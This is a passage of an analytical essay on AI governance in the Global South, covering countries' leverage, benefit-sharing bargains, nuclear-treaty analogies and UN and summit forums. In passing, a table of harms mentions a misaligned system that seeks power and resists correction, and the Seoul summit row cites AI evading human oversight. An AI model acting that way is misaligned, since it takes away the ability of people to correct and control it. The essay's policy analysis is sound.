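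Both examples also show developing countries winning looser rules for themselves. A large group can do this by refusing to agree until it gets an exception. To win stricter rules for American companies, it would need the American government to accept them. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with strong support from Africa and Latin America, but no nuclear-armed country has joined. Small island states and their allies did better with the Paris climate agreement. They got a goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the text, though the agreement doesn't force anyone to meet it.

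The history therefore supports the paper's warning more than its hopes. Abungu and colleagues feared that governments would come to see highly capable AI as essential for development. Those governments might then oppose strict international rules, weaken their own privacy laws to attract developers, and keep labelling cheap. Abungu and colleagues saw signs of this in a report by the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria, who argued that even a fraction of the growth AI might bring to the United States and China would transform African economies.

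Similar arguments are now common. According to IAPP, the World Economic Forum and McKinsey estimate that AI could raise Latin America's productivity by 1.9 to 2.3 per cent a year, compared with growth of only 0.4 per cent a year over the past 25 years. Americas Quarterly reports that China's government has called AI an international public good and promised to support the Global South, while the American plan concentrates on removing regulation. Neither government suggests that poorer countries should want less AI. Other arguments stress fairness and national control. In 2026, civil-society groups and academics from Latin America and the Caribbean made this case to the UN in *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* ("Fair, sovereign and inclusive AI governance").

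These growth forecasts are about using AI in general. A clinic in Kenya can benefit from a model that reads X-rays, and farmers from one that recognises crop diseases, without anyone building a system that outperforms the best humans at everything. A government could therefore welcome current AI and still support limits on training the most advanced systems. The authors feared that officials would not make this distinction, and suggested training conferences to teach them about the risks. They also wanted these countries to join the talks early, so that new rules would not arouse suspicion.

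Some officials will oppose delaying highly capable AI even if they understand the risk. If the technology would bring cures and cheap energy, delay would do the most harm in countries where people are poor and ill now. These officials may also suspect that rich countries want to keep the technology for themselves. They could easily adapt Modi's argument about carbon to AI, and it would probably be as popular.

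### ORCG's five reasons for Latin America

ORCG made a similar case for one region in the article *On the global importance of Latin America in AI governance*. According to ORCG's summary, the region might attract compute providers, use its diplomatic tradition, experience society-wide risks, supply technical talent, and pass regulation that makes a difference. Like the 2023 paper, the article is mostly about what could happen. It does not cover feedback workers or people who alter open-weight models.

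Companies are investing in compute in Latin America, though on a modest scale. Google is building an $850 million data centre in Uruguay, Amazon has committed $5 billion in Mexico and Microsoft is investing $2.7 billion in Brazil, according to Levy Yeyati in *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush*. He warns governments against misreading the opportunity. Much of this money is for ordinary cloud services, which can run anywhere with good connections and are weak evidence of where companies will train their best models. The two Brazilian projects in the table above would be a bigger change if completed.

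Countries without leading AI companies can find AI talent more easily than they can keep it. Digital Watch's *Latin America struggling to join the global AI race* reports that the region has about 8 per cent of the world's people but attracts 1 per cent of investment in AI. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reports that most countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer ones. Researchers who leave give their home countries little leverage.

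In 1967, Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from the region, and all five recognised nuclear powers later promised to respect it. The treaty worked partly because it mainly bound the countries that wanted it. Latin American governments could similarly ban the training of dangerous AI models in the region, but this would have little effect while companies train them elsewhere.

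Latin America is also less organised on AI than it was on nuclear weapons. Its joint initiatives don't oblige anyone to regulate in a particular way, according to Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, though they could draw attention to safety. The Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) recommends informal diplomacy that includes companies and civil society, which would at least be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

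The clearest result so far came from regulation in Brazil. In July 2024 the country's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta switched off some of its AI tools there, and the authority lifted the ban the following month after the company agreed to tell users more clearly how to opt out. The dispute was about privacy, but it shows that regulators in a market of over 200 million people can make a big company change its behaviour. Smaller countries would find this harder. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* describes progress in the region as slow, and experts cited in Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* warn that European-style rules could overstretch the region's regulators.

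The risk of large-scale harm is a reason for Latin Americans to care about AI, but it gives them no power over the technology. If a serious failure happened in Latin America first, local researchers could help indirectly by documenting it, which would warn other governments.

### Which countries have leverage

Of the countries without leading AI companies, India is the best placed to affect catastrophic risk by nearly every measure. It has large data-centre projects, a huge number of developers, a market that companies want and a history of leading other countries in negotiations. Its main weakness is dependence on American chips and, for many of its largest sites, American companies. Despite this dependence, India could probably require companies to report large training runs, because reporting would be a small burden. A rule that stopped a run would be much harder to enforce.

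Malaysia and the Gulf states have narrower leverage, which comes from the data centres they host. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich and barely feature in the 2023 paper, but their governments could soon have more say over where companies train models than any in Africa or Latin America. Singapore has skilled people and competent agencies, but very little land or spare electricity. Brazil's influence comes mainly from its market and its diplomats, and would grow if its planned data centres were built.

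Feedback work gives Kenya and the Philippines little leverage, and it may give them less as developers turn to software and specialists. Most other countries in the Global South have little that AI companies need and can't easily find elsewhere, but they do have votes in the UN General Assembly, where African states hold 54 of the 193 seats. The Assembly can't bind a company in California, but it can decide whether a set of global rules looks legitimate. How these countries vote will depend partly on whether their governments see catastrophic risk as their problem.

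## Why poorer governments might act on advanced AI, and what they could ask in return

A government that could influence advanced AI still needs a reason to spend money and goodwill on it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, gave six. Its five authors, three of whom had worked at ILINA, expected highly capable AI within five to ten years. One of the three, Marie Victoire Iradukunda, was a former ILINA fellow who was by then studying at Harvard Law School.

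### Six reasons to care

| Harm | How AI would cause it | Why poorer countries are more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher economy | Companies automate work they now send abroad, such as IT services and telemarketing, and later manual work | Cheap labour is their main advantage in trade |
| Deadlier wars | Autonomous weapons cost attackers fewer soldiers and let small groups do more damage | Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 |
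| Lasting dictatorship | AI agents watch, censor and threaten opponents around the clock | Many have a recent history of autocracy, weak courts or no data-protection law |
| Manipulation | Systems that know a lot about their users and talk naturally win their trust | People trust AI more, and fewer adults can read |
| Loss of culture | Models learn Western norms from their training data and from the people who judge their answers | They would depend on models built elsewhere |
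| Mass death | A misaligned system seeks power and resists correction | No special exposure, but the victims would have gained least from the technology |

The economic argument draws heavily on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If a British bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses export income and the bank keeps the savings. Better robots could later have the same effect on factory work, which has been the usual route out of poverty. This argument is mostly theoretical, and AI could also make Filipino workers more productive. Abungu and colleagues expect richer countries to gain more because they have better infrastructure and more skilled workers.

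Although armed groups in poor countries might be unable to afford advanced weapons, the paper points out that foreign governments often supply them. It mentions accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates armed the sides in Sudan's war. Smuggling and falling prices would also make the weapons easier to get. This argument works well for drones, which are cheap and easy to move. It is weaker for a highly capable AI model, which might need a server full of expensive chips, though a foreign backer could run it remotely.

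The risk of AI-enabled dictatorship is an awkward argument to put to governments, since an autocrat may see cheap surveillance as a benefit. The paper reports concerns that Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and politicians. It is also written for researchers and civil society, who have more reason to object.

The evidence on manipulation is weaker. One survey found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, and another study linked less education to belief in scientific misinformation. Neither tested whether AI systems can manipulate people in poorer countries more easily than people in rich ones.

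To support their argument about culture, Abungu and colleagues cite a study that compared OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer model gave far more secular answers, which the study's researchers attributed to RLHF. Abungu and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on local data would help much, because it is very hard to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. But Gade's work on Llama 2 showed that some of this training is easy to undo when the weights are public. Giving a model a different outlook on family or religion may be harder than stopping it from refusing requests.

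The paper's argument about mass death is the general one about misalignment. It adds that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, including some in southern Africa. Apart from extinction and new biological weapons, the paper mostly discusses harms that fall short of a global catastrophe. A minister could accept that all of these are real risks and conclude that the country needs a jobs policy, controls on drones and a privacy law. The paper concedes that existing AI could cause some version of these harms, but argues that more capable systems would make them much worse.

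### What the CIGI paper asks governments to do

Abungu and colleagues think national rules would achieve little on their own. People could use virtual private networks to reach a banned model, as they do to get around China's internet controls. A government could try to slow a model down at the data centres that run it, but it may not know which ones those are, and they may be abroad.

The paper also reports no known case of a regulator in the Global South investigating the use of AI in its society. Brazil's order to Meta five months earlier was about training data rather than the use of AI, so the claim may be true on a narrow reading, but it understates what a regulator in a large country can do.

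They recommend acting while companies are still developing the technology. Governments should appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, address its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on poorer countries. Researchers and campaigners can press their own governments, or persuade colleagues in rich countries to press theirs.

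The study groups would be cheap and could start at once. The coalitions are harder to assess because the paper doesn't say what they should demand, or what they could offer or withhold. Most of the sources of leverage in Abungu's 2023 paper are weak outside a few countries.

### Is safety a cost or a condition of innovation?

Finance ministers may worry that safety rules will slow the growth they hope to get from AI. In a Brookings commentary, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that lasting innovation depends on safety because safeguards prevent expensive failures, give people the confidence to use a new technology, and offer investors predictable rules.

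Their example of an expensive failure is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. They blame neglect of local risks. The plant stands near a volcano, so an early, honest safety review might have saved most of the money. But corruption and the fall of President Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 also helped end the project, and AI safety rules would not have prevented either.

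M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, is cited as an example of how security and institutional backing can reassure customers. Safaricom, the phone company that runs it, had to keep customers' money in a separate trust. But Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, years before the country had detailed mobile-payment rules. M-PESA therefore shows the value of a few well-chosen safeguards, and also gives some support to people who want to regulate later.

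The commentary describes public trust in AI as high in these countries. If so, new safeguards can't increase adoption much. The CIGI paper treats the same trust as a weakness, because trusting people are easier to manipulate. A better argument for safeguards would be that they keep trust from collapsing after a scandal.

Wiaterek and colleagues gave no example of an investor who chose a country for its AI rules rather than something like its electricity supply. Their examples also concern technology that people use locally. These examples support testing a diagnostic tool before hospitals buy it, but they give Kenya less reason to spend money on the risk that a company in California loses control of a model.

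### The objection from present needs

In low- and middle-income countries, about 70 per cent of children can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. A government with these problems employs few people who understand software, and if they study future AI, they have less time for work such as repairing the hospital records system.

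The objection is strongest for small countries. The value of Malawi's work on catastrophic risk depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much Malawi can reduce that likelihood. That reduction may be close to zero. If the United States and China prevent a catastrophe, Malawians will be safe whether or not their government helped.

Some people who care about future generations also worry that a country can't secure its future while it neglects poverty and unemployment. Longtermists who work in Africa reply that a government doesn't have to choose between the present and the future, because better schools and regulators, and officials who can plan beyond the next election, would help with today's problems as well as with whatever AI brings.

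To test that reply, suppose Kenya opened an office where hospitals, banks and members of the public could report harm from AI. It might employ eight people at an average of $30,000 a year and spend another $160,000 on premises, software and legal advice. The total of $400,000 would pay for 50 nurses at $8,000 each.

Most reports would probably be about everyday harm, such as voice-cloning fraud, lending software that wrongly rejects applicants, or faulty medical tools. Six of the eight staff could handle these. The other two could look for signs of more serious danger, keep in touch with AI companies and foreign safety institutes, and plan for emergencies. If Kenya wanted the office for everyday harm anyway, adding the work on severe risks would cost about $100,000, roughly the cost of employing 12 to 13 nurses.

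Both kinds of work would use the same database, legal powers and technical knowledge. If criminals used AI to attack the power grid, the office would already know whom to call. The office would be much less useful against a misaligned model in a foreign laboratory, since nobody in Kenya would see the warning signs. If thousands of fraud complaints came in, the two specialists might also spend their time on those, so the office would need a rule that protects their time.

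A single severe incident could cost far more than the office. Wiaterek and colleagues report that a 2022 ransomware attack on over 20 government agencies in Costa Rica cost the country about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP. The same share of Kenya's economy of roughly $120 billion would be $2.9 billion. The office would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of such an attack by about one in 7,000, but there is no evidence that it would achieve even this small a reduction. The attackers in Costa Rica also didn't need advanced AI, and secure backups might have limited the damage more than any reporting system.

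The East African Community could run one office for its eight member states at about $50,000 per country. Finding eight qualified people may be a bigger problem than the cost. Sharing an office would also give more countries access to the scarce experts, although governments may hesitate to report embarrassing failures to their neighbours.

The reply therefore works for emergencies that a country would have to handle itself, and for work that an institution it already needs could take on with little extra effort. It is much weaker for preventing a catastrophe abroad. A poor government would have a better reason to help prevent one if other countries paid it to.

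### Safety rules in exchange for a share of the benefits

Benefit sharing can be part of a bargain as well as an act of charity. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes several forms it could take, including subsidised cloud computing, a shared pool of compute, lower prices for AI systems in poorer countries, and a global fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends.

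A bargain would make some of this conditional on safety rules. Without it, each country has an incentive to let others accept the rules while it attracts the developers who want to avoid them. The bargain needs both good inspections and believable promises. Suppose a company offers a country $100 million a year to host a data centre without a reporting rule, and richer countries offer $150 million a year in benefits to those that enforce one. If inspectors would catch a cheat half the time, the expected loss from cheating is $75 million, which is less than the company's offer, so cheating pays. If they would catch it 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss is $120 million and the country should comply. But if its officials think there is only an 80 per cent chance that the benefits will arrive, the expected loss falls to $96 million and cheating pays again.

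The main proposals differ in how much they require of countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit the compute anyone could use to train a model. In return, it offers only a promise to work in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would concentrate the most advanced research in one international body while everyone else observed a moratorium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme in which countries that meet safety standards get a certificate and must restrict trade in AI products with countries without one.

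Dennis and colleagues suggest a "Grand Bargain" led by the United States. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining income redistribution, the transfer of technology and skills, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

| Proposal | What countries would get | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | Good-faith efforts to distribute benefits | A limit on training compute |
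| MAGIC | A share of the benefits, but not necessarily access to the research | A moratorium on advanced development elsewhere |
| Certification | Trade in AI products with other certified countries | Safety standards, and limits on trade with outsiders |
| Dennis and colleagues' bargain | Access to AI's benefits | Safe development, and no transfer of high-risk models to non-members |
| Adan and colleagues' framework | Income, technology and training | Limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities |

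The certification scheme is the only one in the table that penalizes countries for staying out. That could make more countries join, but a poor country that can't afford to meet the standards would lose access to AI, so it would need help with the costs first.

Joanna Wiaterek, who worked with Adan on the framework, co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) to study the conflict between fair access and security. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, hosts CASA, which aims to include countries that have had little say over technology while keeping safeguards against misuse.

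Others doubt that access is the best form of help. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) discusses a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to advanced systems, but questions whether it would improve lives as much as other development projects. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) likewise argues that AI's value to poorer countries depends on what is holding them back. Where the main problem is a lack of roads or electricity, money would be more useful than access to computing power.

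### What the nuclear bargain achieved

Dennis and colleagues compare their proposal to "Atoms for Peace", the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The idea became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

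About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer have nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much the treaty's offer of nuclear technology contributed. South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, so most African members have received no nuclear electricity, although many use nuclear methods in medicine and farming. Several richer members had American protection, which was probably worth more to them than help with reactors. Many countries also felt safer if their neighbours had no bomb.

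Nuclear material is easier to inspect than AI would be. Inspectors can measure uranium and seal containers, but anyone can copy a trained model onto a set of disks. The closest equivalent to uranium is the large stock of chips needed to train the most capable models, so several proposals concentrate on compute.

The two sides' bargaining positions were also more equal in 1968. Sweden and other industrial countries could have built a nuclear bomb, so their promise not to was valuable. Kenya couldn't build a frontier model in the near future, so other countries will offer little in return for its promise not to try.

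### Could access spread the danger?

Sharing civilian nuclear technology sometimes helped countries build the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, both meant for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, later argued that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they attract attention and make sanctions more costly.

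With AI, the danger depends on what countries share. Publishing a model is the riskiest way to give access. Access over the internet is safer because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off an account. Cash doesn't spread capability directly, though a government could spend it on chips. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing technology could bring a country close enough to the leaders that it decides to join the race. This is a serious concern with China or a Gulf state, but not much of one with Malawi.

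The forms of access that are safest for the world leave poorer countries most dependent, because a developer that can cut off a terrorist can also cut off a government. Compute in a country's own data centre would give the country more independence, but outsiders would have less control over how people use it. CASA's aim of combining access with security is hardest to achieve where independence and outside control conflict. Tools for defending networks or detecting epidemics are a good place to start, because they protect other countries too.

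### Would richer countries keep their promises?

Poorer countries have reason to be sceptical. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and first reached that figure in 2022. COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but managed fewer than half. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also describe a mixed record in health and space, and say past efforts rarely corrected imbalances of power.

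A broken promise could leave a country worse off than no promise. Dennis and colleagues point out that a government that plans its services around foreign AI becomes more vulnerable if the supplier withdraws it. Promises can also come with conditions that have little to do with safety, such as a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud services.

Poorer countries could reduce this risk by asking for benefits in advance. Once engineers have trained and a data centre has opened, a foreign government can't easily take those gains back, although it could still stop supplying new chips. A country could also introduce obligations in stages, with a reporting rule when the first payment arrives and inspections after the second. These measures protect the recipient but move the risk to the donor, who might pay and then see the country weaken its rules. Having a neutral institution hold the money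 would reassure both sides.

### What weak states could trade

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for countries that can make demands because of their market or their place in the AI supply chain. Their main candidate is India, OpenAI's second-largest market. India's size and strategic importance have already won it benefits in nuclear trade that smaller countries had to earn by following the rules. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with it.

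Large powers may offer access to AI for their own reasons. In 2024, a partnership led by the United States pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries, or less than $800,000 each if about 130 countries share it. In July 2025, President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, partly to compete with China. The order didn't require buyers to adopt AI safety rules. A country that can buy American or Chinese systems without accepting such rules has little need for a safety bargain, and many companies already sell access almost everywhere. In a summary of their report with colleagues, Clare, Manning and Dennis accept that market forces could make some benefit sharing redundant.

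How much a country can ask for also depends on what it gives up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that if the United States wants another state to abandon its advanced AI programme, it may have to share power as well as benefits, for example by giving that state some control over the technology. Most poorer countries have no such programme, so they would be asked to give up less and could expect less in return.

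A weaker country can sometimes get a better deal by withholding something specific. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a system in which manufacturers promise vaccines and other help in return for access to samples. Indonesia's refusal was effective and controversial because it also put other countries at risk.

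Few countries have anything that AI developers badly need. Malaysia could offer to monitor its data centres and chip exports, but Malawi would have to bargain as part of a group. Before any large training runs take place in Africa, the continent's countries could jointly require companies to report them. Developers would lose little by agreeing, so they would offer little in return. But countries could easily adopt the rule now, and they would be in a stronger position if large data centres came later.

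## Which countries take part in international talks on AI

Countries that hope to trade their cooperation for access to AI need somewhere to negotiate. In 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI published Adan's essay *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* on its website. Adan argued that rich countries were underestimating the value of inviting others to their talks. Many early discussions took place in the G7, the OECD (a group of mainly rich countries) and the Global Partnership on AI. Adan counted four Global South countries among the OECD's 38 members and five among the partnership's 29.

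### Arguments for small and large forums

Adan gave three reasons why officials in rich countries might prefer small groups. A few similar countries can agree faster than a large and varied group. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so an agreement among them could remove much of it. Rules that start in a small group can also spread later, as the EU's data-protection law did. More than 130 countries eventually agreed to the OECD's plan for a minimum tax on large companies.

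She thought five arguments for inviting more countries early deserved more weight:

- **Compliance:** AI capabilities spread, so most rules will eventually need many countries to apply them.
- **Commitment:** governments that feel valued at the start are more likely to stay involved, and can object to terms that would put others off.
- **Rival coalitions:** if Western countries leave others out, China may organise them instead.
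- **Expertise:** these countries have policy specialists, people who label data, and experience of problems that are rarer in rich countries.
- **Fairness:** AI products affect people everywhere, so their governments should have a say in the rules.

How many countries need to take part depends on the danger. Adan's example was software for designing biological agents, which needs little computing power. One country that let a developer publish a dangerous version could put everyone at risk. Frontier models are different. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) notes in a footnote that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced ones get more expensive. The United States and China could therefore do most of what is needed to prevent an accident with a new frontier model, but a rule on biological software would need many more countries.

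The fairness argument for including more countries holds even if their participation makes no difference to safety. But it concerns fairness to people, and inviting an autocrat doesn't give his citizens a say.

### Did exclusion sink two earlier treaties?

Adan cited the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as examples of the danger of leaving countries out. She wrote that both "seemingly faltered" because exclusion had made other countries mistrustful, but little historical evidence supports this explanation.

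OECD members began negotiating the investment agreement in 1995 and gave up in 1998. They disagreed about exceptions for films and other cultural goods, and about American sanctions on foreign companies doing business in Cuba. Campaigners published a leaked draft, and France withdrew in October 1998. Many developing countries also disliked the agreement, but they couldn't stop it. The negotiators had planned to invite them to join later, so their mistrust might have limited the treaty's reach if it had been adopted.

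Mexico and Morocco helped negotiate the counterfeiting agreement, but Brazil, China and India did not. The agreement failed mainly in Europe, where crowds protested against secret drafting and possible restrictions on the internet. The European Parliament rejected it in July 2012 by 478 votes to 39. In both cases governments harmed themselves more by withholding information from their own citizens than by leaving out poorer countries.

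Adan cited the minimum tax in support of the opposing view, but she could have used it to make her own point better. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to join the deal in 2021. African governments then asked for a tax convention under the UN, where they have more votes. The General Assembly backed them in November 2023 by 125 votes to 48, with most rich countries opposed. The rules spread from a small group of countries, but dissatisfied countries also set up a rival process.

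### The count of 118 absent countries

Campaigners for wider participation often say that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven countries took part in all of them. The figures come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that began work in October 2023. It looked at the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from Bletchley Park and Seoul.

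| UN regional group | Member states | Absent from all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The six African countries that took part in at least one were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

The figure of seven countries is less informative than it seems, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. Nine countries took part in all six of the others.

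The advisory body also left out regional agreements and everything the UN had done. Nearly every government supported UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so a list that included them would leave out hardly any country. The body disclosed this choice, but the narrower list made the new UN forums it was recommending look more necessary.

Others repeated the number without these limits. According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, a UN press release described the 118 countries as missing altogether. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) placed them outside every significant international initiative.

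The count also gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria had each joined at least one initiative, so the share of the world's people without representation was much smaller than the share of countries.

Finally, it records whether a government endorsed a text, which is a poor guide to the government's influence or commitment. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but none of them had signed it by July 2025, when it had 16 signatories. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adopted the OECD's principles without being members of the OECD. This counts against Adan's argument about commitment, although the principles were much easier to accept because, unlike the convention, they are not binding.

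### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

More countries took part in each AI summit after 2024, in the series that began in Britain. The table covers the main statement from each summit and uses the ministers' statement for Seoul.

| Summit | Who endorsed the statement | Who led the work | Catastrophic risk in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Britain | A warning of possible "catastrophic" harm |
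| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | South Korea and Britain | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and evasion of human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | France, with India as co-chair | Almost none |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | India | Little, with security one theme among several |

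Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda endorsed the Bletchley declaration, as did China. But Britain published it on the first day of the summit, so governments must have settled the wording beforehand. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU discussed how governments and companies would test new models. The same group issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Singapore was the only member that anyone might place in the Global South.

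India had more control over the later summits. As host of the New Delhi summit, it could choose the themes, and it gave more room to skills, access and economic growth. The summit also launched a network for testing AI in more languages. ITU says India and the African Union actively helped shape the outcomes in Paris, but that a few countries still dominate the choice of agenda.

Catastrophic risk faded from the statements as more countries signed them, but the timing is weak evidence that poorer countries caused this, because rich countries changed their positions in the same period. France wanted a summit about investment and public benefits. In his Paris speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against too much regulation. Britain, which had put catastrophe on the agenda in 2023, declined to sign in Paris partly because the statement contained too little about national security.

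Some governments in the Global South have since asked for stricter rules than Washington wants. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's The Tribune. The leaders of Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, as did those of Germany and Canada, but the United States and China did not. The signatories wanted mandatory testing with outside review, and incident reports between governments. They also asked the UN to consider a body that could check compliance and call states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

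### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN now has two AI forums of its own, a scientific panel that reviews the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss it. Governments promised both in September 2024, and the General Assembly set out the rules for them in August 2025.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, chosen from across 140 countries. The rules allow at most two members of any one nationality, so Americans and Chinese together can't hold more than four seats. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace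 Prize in 2021. Members serve as individuals, and the regional balance doesn't show where they work.

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. It covered the benefits of AI, present harms and the control of advanced systems. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. This concentration supports the argument for small forums, at least for frontier models. The panel attributed the gap between countries both to unequal access to AI and to unequal capacity to influence its development. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

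The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of consultations. The four themes were safe and trustworthy AI, AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, and human rights and oversight.

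In the consultations, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, which shows how wider participation can change priorities. The figures group all governments together, so it's unclear whether poorer countries account for the difference. The two aims partly overlap. Training people to test AI models builds capacity and improves safety, but subsidizing ordinary business software does little for safety.

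The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption and economic growth. A meeting open to every country can't do much about frontier models if the country with most of the computing power takes little interest.

At a Brookings discussion later that month, more than one participant saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract. The participants spoke anonymously, so it is impossible to tell how many came from the Global South. Some African critics were unhappy with the meeting.

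The UN process also supports the argument that large groups are slow. Britain held the Bletchley summit five months after announcing it in June 2023, while the UN took 21 months from promising a dialogue to holding the first session. The panel's mandate runs for three years, but the General Assembly has approved only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Rival coalitions

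Adan's warning about rival coalitions has partly come true. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. In June 2026, China's top diplomat was promoting a global cooperation body while the G7 discussed access to American models for "trusted partners" (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). Delegates in Shanghai warned that a divided system could isolate emerging markets and leave advanced computing in rich countries (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

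Exclusion probably did not cause this. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration and had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before that summit. Competition with the United States gave it enough reason to seek allies. Participants in the Brookings discussion also noted that few African countries had joined the new organisation, though most had been absent from all seven initiatives in the UN count. Some dismissed the organisation as being for show, with no clear commitments.

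The United States is also recruiting partners. In June 2026, ten new partners, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue less than two weeks later, and Kazakhstan's leader signed the call for control of frontier models in September. Countries can join both camps, and competing offers can improve their bargaining position, but the two camps' technical standards could conflict.

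Chinese projects can also invite outsiders without giving them much control. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a system centred on the UN in which all countries are fairly represented. Experts from Brazil and Sri Lanka contributed, but everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese institution or for the World Internet Conference, the Beijing-based body that published the proposal.

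### Washington and Beijing talk alone

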